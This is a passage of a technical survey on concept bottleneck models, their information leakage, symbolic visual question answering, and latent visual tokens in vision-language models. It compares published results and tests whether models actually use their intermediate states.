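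The independent and sequential models came much closer to the reference, but the sequential model still beat it on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09. That model's g was trained without the answers, so the answer loss cannot be the only source of leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only safe variant.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) explains how this can happen. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a sequential model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither the training data nor the test data contained any fours or fives, so both concepts were always false. A classifier using the true values could only guess, yet the model was right 69% of the time.

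The probability g gives that an image is a 4 reflects how far the image lies from the boundary g has learned for that concept. Images of different digits lie at different distances, so the two probabilities together roughly locate the image, and f can learn which locations correspond to odd digits. g leaks this information without being trained to, because the probability of one property normally varies with the image's other properties.

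Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a necessary concept has no label. The model had to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had labels for only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A network given the true values of the two labelled concepts reached 0.875, while a joint bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third number in its values for the other two. Adding an unlabelled slot for the third number did not reliably help, because the slot did not consistently learn that number and sometimes held information about the labelled concepts.

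### Measures and remedies since 2021

Accuracy alone does not reveal leakage, so researchers have tried to measure it directly. Parisini and colleagues compare how much the predicted and the true concept say about the answer:

`CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))`

H(y) is the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain it is before the concepts are known. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the dog-and-cat example, H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true value of "dog" removes 0.31 bits of that, and the predicted value removes all of it, so CTL is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or 0.62. A companion score measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about one another than the true ones do.

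Parisini and colleagues illustrate why such scores are needed with two models of simple 3D shapes that differed only in λ. Both models got every concept and every answer right. Replacing all the concepts with their true values did not reduce one model's accuracy but lowered the other's by 67 percentage points. The model that lost accuracy had the higher CTL, and across eight data settings the correlation between CTL and this kind of accuracy drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

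*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, uses the CTL score, but a low score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored better because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. CTL measures what the concept values contain, so it cannot detect that a model bypasses them.

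*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test, similar to the random-label control for attention. It retrains each model with the concept labels shuffled between images, so that they carry no information about the picture or the answer. A model that still answers well must be using information that the labels don't supply. The paper's own model showed no sign of such leakage in this test or a related one. A "label-free" model, whose concept values come from a ready-made vision-language model instead of annotators, leaked strongly.

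The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before f sees it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the answer. Graded values still gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, as expected. Parisini and colleagues found scores close to zero for rounded, independently trained models on every dataset they tested. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding does not fully solve the problem when there are many concepts, since even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image. Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty from f's input, such as g's uncertainty about whether a blurred animal is a dog.

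In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, raising λ reduced leakage to a minimum above zero, and raising it further made the models learn the answers badly. Leakage was also usually higher when f was too simple for the task, such as a linear layer when the answer depended on combinations of concepts. In that case g computes part of the combination and encodes it in the concept values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces leakage to the auxiliary loss, which rewards a sufficient representation, one that keeps all the information about a concept, but not a minimal one, which keeps nothing else.

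### Answering from a table of objects

A fixed list of concepts suits a fixed question, but when questions vary, the state has to describe the scene in general terms. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents NS-VQA, a model with this kind of state. It was built for CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders.

One network finds the objects and fills in a table with the shape, size, colour, material and 3D position of each. Another translates the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs it on the table. For "What colour is the cube to the left of the large cylinder?", the code selects the large cylinder, keeps the objects to its left, picks out the cube among them and looks up its colour. These operations have no weights, so training cannot shift the function of one to another, as it can with the modules of a neural module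 network.

NS-VQA answered 99.8% of the CLEVR questions correctly after training on 4,000 labelled images and a few hundred labelled programs. People scored 92.6%, and MAC, the network without named modules in Hu and colleagues' study, scored 98.9%.

The design also limits leakage, because the network that fills in the table learns only from labels, as in an independent bottleneck, and most entries are categories. The positions are graded values, but the code only compares them and cannot learn to extract other information from them.

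Because of that same strictness, an error in the table passes uncorrected into the answer. In one version of CLEVR, the training cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and the cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, while the test pictures swap the colours. NS-VQA's accuracy fell to 63.9%, the lowest of the five models compared. The other four scored between 68.7% and 78.8%. NS-VQA's training labels were correct, but the network had learned to recognise shape by colour.

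Yi and colleagues traced the fault to one column of the table and fixed it there. They used a shape recogniser that took only grey-scale pictures as input, which raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4% without changing the rest of the model or using any pictures from the new set. A network that mixes perception and reasoning in the same layers has no separate component that could be fixed in this way.

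### The CLEVRER comparison

*CLEVRER* (2019) introduced a dataset that extends the task to videos of colliding objects. The questions cover what happened, why it happened, what will happen next, and what would have happened if an object had been absent. The paper also introduced NS-DR, a symbolic model that adds a learned motion simulator to the table and program.

By contrast, Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, trained a model called Aloe with the answers as the only labels. An unsupervised network splits each frame into objects and represents each one by a vector. A Transformer then reads the vectors from all frames together with the words of the question. During training, some of the object vectors are hidden, and an auxiliary loss trains the Transformer to reconstruct them. The targets for this loss come from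 the video itself.

| Model | Labels besides answers | What happened (%) | Why (%) | What next (%) | What if (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (V+) | Objects | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | Objects, events, programs | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
| DCL | Programs | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
| Aloe, no auxiliary loss | None | 91.0 | 92.8 | 82.8 | 68.7 |
| Aloe | None | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |

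Aloe beat NS-DR on every kind of question, even without the auxiliary loss, and led by 33 points on the last kind. *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021) describes DCL, a symbolic model that learns its concepts from questions and answers. DCL also beat NS-DR, with fewer labels. MAC (V+) had object labels and did worst, so labels were not enough to make up for an unsuitable architecture.

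A readable state does not have to reduce accuracy. NS-DR's hardest questions depend on its simulator, whose errors grow from frame to frame, and better simulators closed the accuracy gap. *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) kept the symbolic design and replaced the learned simulator with a physics engine that estimates mass and velocity from the video. This raised accuracy over the best earlier model by 4.5% on questions about the future and 11.5% on questions about what would happen if an object were absent.

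Ishay, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Think before You Simulate*, then took the overall lead with another symbolic model. When a question removes an object, their program works out which other objects the removal could affect, and from which collision on. It simulates only those objects from that point and uses the observed paths for everything else. For example, if the question removes a blue object that hits a green one halfway through, the program simulates the green object's path only after that collision. It can do this only because the model has an explicit list of objects and collisions.

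The symbolic models need task-specific code, while Aloe worked unchanged on two other visual reasoning datasets. But its developers acknowledge that its attention weights are harder to interpret than a symbolic program.

Small vision-language models can also either write out their reasoning or answer directly. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), models fine-tuned on CLEVRER to write out reasoning in mixed styles, with boxes for the objects they mention, judged 73.9% of answer options correctly, compared with 90.6% for counterparts that answered directly. These per-option scores are not comparable with the scores in the table. The models also still see the video as they answer, so they do not have to rely on their written reasoning alone.

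### When the vocabulary leaves something out

The table in NS-VQA has no column for shadows, so no program can answer which object casts a shadow on the sphere, however well the network detects the shadow. To move from CLEVR to scenes from the game Minecraft, Yi and colleagues had to define new columns, such as the direction an animal faces, and train the model to fill them in.

NS-VQA also answered questions that people had written freely about CLEVR pictures, with an accuracy of at most 67.8%. Missing vocabulary may explain part of the fall from 99.8%, but unfamiliar wording probably matters too, because an earlier model whose modules read image features directly, rather than a table of labelled objects, reached only 66.6%.

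Parisini and colleagues made a cleaner measurement on birds by training a classifier on the true attributes alone. It named the species correctly every time with all the attributes, and 83.6% of the time with a large share of them removed. They recommend running this check before building a concept bottleneck. If no classifier does well enough on the true concepts, they advise finding more concepts or concluding that the task is unsuitable. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records. The model might learn to encode clues about the spread in "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

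*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete vocabularies are normal and that some leakage is therefore desirable. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck named 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%, with almost the same concept accuracy.

Extra values of this kind usually make corrections useless, because f learns to rely on them instead of the labelled concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalises wrong answers when the true concepts replace the predicted ones and the unlabelled values stay the same. This trains f to take concept information from the labelled values and only the remaining information from the unlabelled ones. With this term, corrections improved the answers. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs that f weighted most for each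 species were also among the five that mattered most in the independent model, compared with 2.0 without the term.

This is good evidence that a model can have a side channel and still respond to corrections. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer, since any of the 500 unlabelled values may have decided between two similar species. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete vocabulary, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong for a model with rounded concepts. Its concepts determine which species it names, even though they may be too few to determine the right one, and a person can retrace every step. With these 22 concepts, that transparency lowers accuracy by about 26 points.

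## Training hidden states to match images, depth and segmentation

Unlike a list of concepts or a table of objects, a hidden vector can represent things its designers didn't name, but nobody can write down its correct value by hand. Researchers therefore run a depth estimator, a segmentation network or an image encoder on a picture, and train the question-answering model so that its hidden vectors match the output.

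### Predicting the features of expert networks

In most vision-language models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called the projector converts those vectors into input for a language model. Training usually has two stages. Pretraining fits the projector on pairs of images and texts. Instruction tuning then trains the projector and the language model together on questions and answers.

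Jain, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Elevating Visual Perception in Multimodal LLMs with Visual Embedding Distillation*, added an auxiliary loss to pretraining. Their model, VisPer-LM, learns from three frozen expert networks. One estimates depth, one divides the image into objects, and one supplies the image features for a picture generator. For each image, an expert produces a target t, which for depth consists of 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. At chosen layers of the language model, a small predictor reads the hidden states and outputs a guess p. The loss for one expert at one layer is

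`L = smoothL1(p, t) + 0.3 · contrastive(p, t)`

The first term is half the squared error for errors below 1 and grows linearly beyond that, so a few large errors add less to the loss than they would under squared error. The contrastive term is low when p resembles the target of its own image more than the targets of other images in the batch. Pretraining adds these losses to the text loss, with a weight of 0.5 for each expert.

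To choose the layers, Jain and colleagues first probed ordinary models. In a 32-layer language model, layers 12 to 24 best predicted the depth and segmentation features. Their best arrangement put the depth loss at layers 8 and 20, the segmentation loss at 10 and 18, and the generation loss at 12 and 20. It averaged 54.1%, compared with 52.4% for one layer per expert and 51.7% for three. They chose this arrangement using benchmarks that also appear in their main results, which may inflate those results a little.

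The language model's weights stay fixed during pretraining, so the auxiliary loss cannot train its layers to compute depth. The loss can change only the predictors, the projector and a few extra input tokens for each expert, so it mostly trains the projector to encode the image in a way that keeps depth information available in the middle layers.

With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the average over seven scores rose from 55.1% to 57.6% with one vision encoder and from 55.3% to 57.3% with another. The paper highlights a gain of 8.7 points on judging depth, which was measured with the second encoder, where the baseline scored only 62.8%. With the first encoder, the baseline already scored 73.3% on depth, and the training added less than a point. Feeding the experts' features into the model as extra input instead gave better depth scores (about 75.5%) but a lower average, and nearly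 halved the model's speed.

A comparison of training stages separates the effect of the loss from that of the extra tokens.

| Version | Average (%) | Depth and distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss, no extra tokens | 53.4 | 61.0 |
| Extra tokens only | 54.2 | 62.9 |
| Auxiliary loss in pretraining | 55.1 | 64.2 |
| Auxiliary loss in both stages | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Almost half of the gain came from the tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute with. Keeping the auxiliary visual loss during instruction tuning eliminated the gain and hurt performance most on the tasks that the labels should help. Jain and colleagues attribute this to interference between the visual and text losses.

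New probes predicted the experts' features better from VisPer-LM than from the same model without the auxiliary loss, especially in the early layers. Across the models compared, depth-probe scores correlated at 0.98 with accuracy on CV-Bench, which tests counting, position, depth and distance. However, some of those models were also trained on different amounts of data, and more data could raise both scores. The correlation also doesn't establish that the models' answers depend on the depth information that probes can decode.

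### How a model learns to produce latent visual tokens

Latent visual tokens form a separate reasoning step between the question and the answer, whereas VisPer-LM's supervised vectors sit inside the ordinary layers. In the definition from *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026), the model writes a start marker, then passes each hidden state directly to the next position as input instead of turning it into a word. After K such vectors, it writes an end marker and returns to text. Each vector can depend on the image, the question and the earlier vectors, but not on the words of the answer.

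The usual training recipe runs as follows:

1. A person or a program makes a helper image for the training example. For a question about a route through a maze, it might be the maze with the route drawn in.
2. An encoder turns the helper image into K target vectors, the oracle latents z\*₁ to z\*_K.
3. The training sequence places these vectors between the markers, after the image and question. At each position, the auxiliary loss penalises the distance between the model's output z_k and the oracle latent z\*_k.
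4. The answer loss trains the words that follow.

Both losses apply in the same training run:

`L = L_answer(y | x, z*) + λ · (1/K) Σ_k d(z_k, z*_k)`

Here x is the image and question, y is the answer, and d is either squared error or one minus the cosine similarity. After training, the model produces the vectors itself, so the helper image is unnecessary.

The model computes its own tokens from the image and the question, so they cannot add anything about the scene that was not already in the image. They can help only by giving the model more steps of computation or by putting information into a form that is easier to use.

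### The gap between training and use

This recipe trains the model to answer from the oracle latents and conditions each latent position on the oracle latents before it. At inference, the model has only the latents it generates. Errors can build up from one latent to the next, and the model may have learned to base its answers on details that its own latents lack.

Suppose the question asks for the number on a distant bus, and the helper image is an enlarged crop. The oracle latents contain the number, so the answer loss trains the model to copy it from them. Without the crop, the model may be unable to tell whether the number is 38 or 88. If both are equally likely, squared error is lowest when the predicted token is the average of the two targets, and that average may represent neither number. The model then has to answer from this averaged vector, although in training it only saw vectors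 that encoded a single number.

The cosine loss ignores vector length, so a token's vector can match its target perfectly by this measure and still be much longer or shorter than the vectors the model learned to answer from.

In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) address the gap with a second training stage. They first train their model, Mirage, with the recipe above, using a cosine loss. They then drop this auxiliary loss, replace the oracle latents with tokens the model generates itself, and train on the text loss alone. The gradient of the text loss flows back through these tokens and adjusts them too.

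On planning routes through small mazes, Mirage's accuracy was 58% with both training stages, 52% with only the second and 21% with only the first. Fine-tuning on the same written reasoning without latent tokens gave 47%, so training to match the helper image lowered accuracy unless the second stage followed. Yang and colleagues think the matching loss over-constrains the model and diverts capacity from the answer. The switch from oracle latents to the model's own tokens could also explain the 21%, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Without the written reasoning, accuracy rose to 72% for ordinary fine-tuning and 76% with latent tokens.

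A fine-tuned model given the helper image itself as input was nearly 100% accurate. The helper image for this task shows the correct route, so Mirage's tokens evidently do not carry all of the image's information through to the answer.

*Mull-Tokens* (Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2025) appends a fixed number of special tokens to the question, for example 20, and computes them all in parallel instead of feeding vectors back in a chain. A warm-up stage trains each token to predict the next word or match the next picture in a worked solution, and later training supervises only the answer. Across four spatial benchmarks, this method scored about 3 points higher on average than fine-tuning on answers alone. Ray and colleagues note that the model could still ignore the tokens and learn to answer directly from the image and question.

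### Four choices of target

The methods differ most in what the oracle latents contain.

| Method | Picture behind the target | Target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | A drawing made for the task, such as a map with the route marked | Averages of the drawing's patch vectors, usually four | Cosine, dropped in the second stage |
| LVR | The relevant region of the input image | The model's own input vectors for the patches in that region | Squared error |
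| Monet | A crop, an annotated image or a new drawing | Vectors learned in an earlier training stage that has access to the picture | Cosine, at every layer |
| Chain-of-Visual-Thought | The input image only | Object masks, depth and edge maps, and image features from expert networks | Error in the reconstructed maps or features |

Averaging, as in Mirage, keeps the target small but blurs fine detail. After the second stage, nothing constrains the tokens to match the target. Yang and colleagues plotted 100 examples from each dataset in two dimensions and found the tokens just outside the cluster of image vectors and well away from the text vectors. This suggests that the tokens remain image-like, but it is not evidence that a token still represents the route through the specific maze in its example.

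Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Visual Reasoning*, take the training target from the input image. A box in the dataset marks the region that matters for the question, and their model, LVR, learns to reproduce the vectors of the patches inside it. The model has already received everything in the target, so in effect it practises retrieving the right part of the image. In principle, the vectors it produces are also fairly easy to inspect, because a reader could look up which patch each one most resembles.

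The most useful baseline for LVR is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. With eight latent tokens, LVR scored 81.7% on V\*, compared with 79.1% for the baseline, and 71.7% on MMVP, compared with 65.7%. MMVP tests whether a model can detect small differences between images. On jigsaw puzzles, LVR scored 52.0% and the baseline 45.3%. The original model also scored 52.0%, so LVR avoided the drop in score caused by ordinary fine-tuning but did not improve on the original model.

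LVR has a further mismatch between training and use. In training, the number of tokens equals the number of patches in the box, but in use the model has no box to determine when it should stop. Li and colleagues tried to teach it a stopping signal, and accuracy on V\* fell to 39.8%. Fixing the number of tokens at 4, 8 or 16 worked best.

*Monet* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) learns its targets instead of taking them from a ready-made encoder. The training data mark the words that report something seen in the helper image, such as "five" in "we are left with five objects". A model is first fine-tuned with the helper images visible, because the original model made almost no use of them. A frozen copy of this fine-tuned model is the teacher. In a second copy, only the latent tokens can see the helper image, so the marked words can get its content only through those tokens. The auxiliary loss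 pushes the hidden states at the marked words to match the teacher's. The resulting latent tokens become the targets for a final model, which never sees the helper image and trains on latent tokens it generates itself.

In the middle stage, the gradient of the auxiliary loss is restricted to passing through the latent tokens. When Wang and colleagues removed this restriction, accuracy on V\* fell from 82.2% to 46.1%. They suspect that the model learned to bypass the tokens during training, lowering the loss without improving them.

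Across five benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning on Monet's data averaged 59.4%, and Monet after its supervised stages averaged 60.0%. Wang and colleagues tried four different numbers of latent tokens at test time and kept the best, which could account for the 0.6-point difference. Their version of reinforcement learning, which also adjusts the latent tokens, had a larger effect, raising Monet's average to 62.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by standard reinforcement learning reached 59.7%.

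Monet's tokens are hard to read. Wang and colleagues left them out of their printed examples because converting them to words gives meaningless results.

### Tokens that decode into pictures

In *Chain-of-Visual-Thought*, Qin, Wei and colleagues (2025) designed the model's tokens so that people can decode and inspect them. The model produces eight tokens for segmentation, four for depth and four for general image features, and one version adds four for edges. During training, a decoder turns the segmentation tokens into object masks and the depth tokens into a depth map. The auxiliary loss compares these with the output of expert networks on the same image. Users can skip the decoding when they only want an answer.

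Each depth token T_i produces a map by

`D_i = softmax(T_i · F_iᵀ)`

and the final depth map is the average of the four. F_i holds the features that the depth expert's own encoder computes from the image, with one vector for each location. The token therefore doesn't have to store the map. It only has to work as a query that picks out the right combination of features, and the expert's encoder contributes the shapes and the detail. The segmentation tokens work similarly, as prompts for the expert's mask decoder.

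A crisp depth map therefore shows that the token is a good query for depth, but the model may encode much less about the scene than the map suggests. One could test this by decoding a token from a different photograph with this photograph's features. If the map still looked right, its information about the scene would come from the expert, not the model.

The supervised tokens improved accuracy. On CV-Bench, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.5%. Fine-tuning without visual tokens raised this to 76.6%, fine-tuning with 16 unsupervised tokens to 75.7%, and the full method to 80.0%. The labels therefore account for roughly 3 to 4 points, and adding tokens without labels didn't help. On V\*, the full method scored only half a point higher than fine-tuning without tokens. Its largest gain over the original model was 14 points on CV-Bench's depth questions, but the training data included 5,000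 questions about relative depth, which may explain part of that gain.

Matching the experts' features directly worked less well than reconstructing their maps, scoring 77.0% rather than 78.7% on CV-Bench with depth tokens alone. Training on one type of label could also help with another type of question. Segmentation tokens alone raised accuracy on depth questions from 72.8% to 80.8%. However, tokens for general image features alone lowered the overall CV-Bench score to 71.3%.

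### A target optimised for the answer

All these targets reflect somebody's prior idea of what is worth representing. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Minds*, let the answer loss decide. They train a separate encoder, the scaffolding encoder, to turn the helper image into four vectors. The question-answering model stays frozen, receives these vectors in its latent positions, and tries to answer. The encoder's loss is simply

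`L = L_answer(y | x, z*)`

so it learns to send whatever helps the frozen model answer correctly. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the question-answering model to produce the same vectors without the helper image, using squared error with a weight of 1 and the answer loss with a weight of 0.5. The model computes the four tokens in parallel.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. Two small networks take the predicted tokens z and output a mean μ and a spread σ. The model then uses z + Δ, where Δ is drawn at random from the normal distribution with those values. Training raises the probability of adjustments that lead to correct answers. Monet's version of reinforcement learning does not vary the latent tokens at random, so it cannot test alternatives to them.

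The first test is FrozenLake, a game in which the model must write out a path across a grid without stepping into a hole. The helper images are heatmaps of a value function, which gives the reward a player can expect from each position. Kang and colleagues trained one model on 4,550 examples with grids from 8×8 to 32×32 squares, and tested it on 100 new layouts per size. The second test covers nine benchmarks of visual perception and reasoning, after training on a dataset whose worked solutions already contain helper images such as crops and diagrams. All the models in the table build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VaLR is another latent-token method that takes its targets from a ready-made vision encoder.

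| Method | FrozenLake, four sizes (%) | FrozenLake, 32×32 (%) | Nine benchmarks (%) | Origin of the nine-benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.0 | 18 | 63.6 | Unmarked |
| LVR | 55.5 | 22 | 65.7 | 2 copied, 7 rerun |
| Mirage | 57.3 | 24 | 63.3 | Re-implemented |
| Chain-of-Visual-Thought | 59.5 | 27 | 65.3 | 6 copied, 3 rerun |
| Monet | 62.0 | 31 | 66.5 | 4 copied, 5 rerun |
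| VaLR | 65.5 | 36 | 68.1 | Retrained |
| Scaffolding encoder | 72.0 | 52 | 70.9 | New |
| Scaffolding encoder and reinforcement learning | 75.0 | 55 | 73.9 | New |

The FrozenLake comparison is more trustworthy because Kang and colleagues trained every baseline themselves on the same data, and the latent methods had the same helper images. With 100 layouts per size, the score for a single size has a standard error of up to 5 points, but the lead at 32×32 is much larger.

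The scores in the nine-benchmark column come from different sources. "Copied" scores are taken from the original paper, and "rerun" scores are reproduced with the original model or code, so those models had different training data. According to the paper's key, unmarked scores are copied, but the paper gives no source for the plain fine-tuning row.

Some of the copied scores are inconsistent. On MMVP, Li and colleagues measured 66.7% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 71.7% for LVR. Kang and colleagues list LVR's 71.7% next to 56.0% for the original model, which makes a gain of 5 points look like one of nearly 16. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, they list 39.7% for the original model. That matches Wang and colleagues' score for the reasoning questions alone, while the score for the whole benchmark was 45.8%. The stated improvement of 17.6 points on this benchmark is therefore probably about 6 points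 too high.

A controlled comparison in the appendix avoids these problems. Its two models were trained on the same data with the same method and differed only in their targets. The model with the learned target averaged 70.9% on the nine benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the model with a frozen target made of averaged image features, and it scored higher on every benchmark. This is good evidence that the choice of target matters, although the difference is smaller than the gap between Mirage and the full method in the main table.

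Replacing the frozen target with a learned one raised accuracy on FrozenLake from 57.8% to 72.0%. Training only a small pooling module on top of a frozen encoder gave 4.3 points of this gain, and training the encoder as well gave about 10 more. The extra trainable weights explain little of the gain, because tuning the vision encoder in plain fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 52.0% to 56.5%. Reinforcement learning added 5.2 points to the model with the frozen target, which still left it 9 points behind the model with the learned target and no reinforcement learning.

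To address the gap between oracle latents and the model's own tokens, Kang and colleagues also trained a variant in which later text and tokens depend on the model's own predictions during training, as they do at inference. It averaged 79.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 80.2% for the standard version, and took 3.2 times as long to train. They conclude that the matching loss keeps the predicted tokens close enough to their targets. But the result would be the same if the model's answers made little use of the tokens, so the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

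### What a learned target means for a human reader

No human standard defines the learned target, which consists of four vectors that were useful to another network. Matching a depth map means matching the depth of the scene, but even a perfect match to these vectors would not show whether the model has understood the picture.

The target might even encode the answer rather than the scene. In FrozenLake, the heatmap shows the value of every square, so a player can find a good path by moving to better squares, and the heatmap largely reveals the solution. The scaffolding encoder could compress it into a code for the list of moves, which would satisfy its loss as well as a compact picture of the grid would. This resembles leakage in concept bottlenecks, except that here no labels define what the vectors should mean. The risk is probably smaller on the nine benchmarks, where Kang and colleagues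 report that the helper images show intermediate evidence and not the solution. Even there, a crop that contains the requested word also contains the answer.

A second experiment compared two helper images, the heatmap and the grid with the best path drawn in red arrows. The arrows are easier for a person to follow, but they were the better label only when the encoder was frozen and could not adapt to the task. The arrows gave 61.0% and the heatmap 57.8% with the frozen encoder, compared with 68.0% and 72.0% with the learned encoder.

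The paper and its appendix report no test of what the learned vectors contain, such as decoding them into a picture or swapping them between two grids to see whether the path changes. The appendix does report experiments that vary the number of tokens, the loss weights and the model size. The target's large effect on accuracy is only indirect evidence that the model uses the tokens to answer, because the auxiliary loss also changes weights that the model uses for everything else.

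These results do not prove that a readable target has to reduce accuracy. In Kang and colleagues' FrozenLake comparison, Chain-of-Visual-Thought beat LVR and Mirage even though its tokens are the most readable. VaLR beat Monet, even though Monet learns its target. In the experiments, a target fixed in advance did worse than one tuned to the task, but a tuned target could still be readable if its training required it. One could train the scaffolding encoder on two losses, one for the answer and one for redrawing the helper image from the four vectors. Unlike the decoder in Chain-of-Visual-Thought, this one would need to work without the original image, so that the drawing could come only from the vectors. Any resulting fall in accuracy would measure the effect of requiring the vectors to be readable.

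## Whether the answer depends on the supervised hidden states

A gain in accuracy does not prove that a model uses its latent visual tokens to answer. To test whether it does, researchers let the model generate the tokens, then overwrite them before it answers, keeping the image and question unchanged. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they replace the tokens with.

| Replacement | If the answers stay the same | If the answers change |
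|---|---|---|
| Zeros or random noise | The model can do without the contents | It used the contents, or the unfamiliar vectors disrupted it |
| Tokens from another example | The model probably does not use what is specific to this example | It uses the contents, most clearly if it gives the answer that the other example's tokens imply |
| Nothing, with the whole span removed | The model can do without the contents and the extra steps of computation | It needed one of these, or it needs the format it learned in training |
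| Oracle latents | Better tokens would not help this model | If accuracy rises, the model's own tokens were the weak point |

Suppose a latent token encodes a red mug that is also visible in the photograph. Replacing the token with zeros leaves the photograph as a source, so the model may still answer "red" even if it normally uses the token. Replacing it with a token from a photograph of a blue mug makes the two sources conflict, so a model that uses the token should then sometimes answer "blue". Accuracy may not reveal these changes, since as many answers may change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

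### Four models that do as well with the wrong tokens

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) ran these tests on LVR, Monet and two similar models, ILVR and LanteRn. ILVR produces several blocks of latent tokens and takes its targets from a slowly changing copy of itself. LanteRn encodes a crop of the relevant region separately and averages its features into a few vectors. Each of the four models has 3 or 7 billion parameters.

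The most complete results come from VisCoT, a dataset that marks the image region needed to answer each question. These marked regions allowed the experimenters to compute oracle latents. LVR, LanteRn and Monet all used VisCoT as their main training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and "RL" marks versions also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | LanteRn, RL | Monet | Monet, RL |
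|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| Oracle latents | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |
| From a crop of an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |

The most useful comparison is the unrelated crop, whose tokens resemble those the model saw in training but describe a different picture. These tokens never changed accuracy by more than two points. Oracle latents, which encode the region the question is about, added at most four points.

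Before reinforcement learning, Monet's accuracy was 76% with its latent tokens intact, 41% with them replaced by zeros, and 78% with no latent tokens at all. Since the model did as well without the tokens, the zeros must have lowered accuracy by disrupting it, rather than by removing information it depended on.

Viveiros and colleagues also tested the models on V\* and on BLINK, a set of visual perception tasks. For every model on both benchmarks, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within two points of normal. Picking the best of four replacements after seeing the results makes this finding slightly more likely, but the unrelated-crop row on VisCoT doesn't involve that selection.

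Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, got similar results with Monet and Mirage. They gave Monet the same vector at every latent position for every question. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V\* and fell by 1.0 on HRBench-4K and 0.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. In Mirage, replacing the real tokens with noise of the same mean and spread made little difference to route planning. In the version that had gone through both training stages, only near-zero vectors caused a large drop, and with them the model started to repeat itself.

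### Why a model learns to ignore its tokens

In VisCoT, the helper image is a crop of the input, so the oracle latents compress information that the model already receives in full. Viveiros and colleagues suspected that, for this reason, training does little to make the model use the latents.

One test of whether answers depend on the supervised hidden states used a dummy-token control with LanteRn's design. One model trained with oracle latents. The other trained on the same data with placeholder tokens, which allow the same number of computing steps but carry no information about the helper image. Both models answered 79% of the held-out questions correctly, even though the first still received oracle latents during the test. With only about 300 questions, the test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

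The researchers then built two tasks in which the tokens should matter. In the first, they masked the relevant region of the input and kept the original crop as the helper image. The second task gives the model three Tetris-like shapes, A, B and C, where B is a rotated copy of A. The model must apply the same rotation to C and choose the result from four candidates. The helper image shows the rotation. The researchers trained a LanteRn model on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested it on 400.

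| Latent tokens | Ordinary crops (%) | Region masked in the input (%) | Shape rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| From an unrelated helper image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Dummy tokens in training and use | 79 | 59 | 34 |

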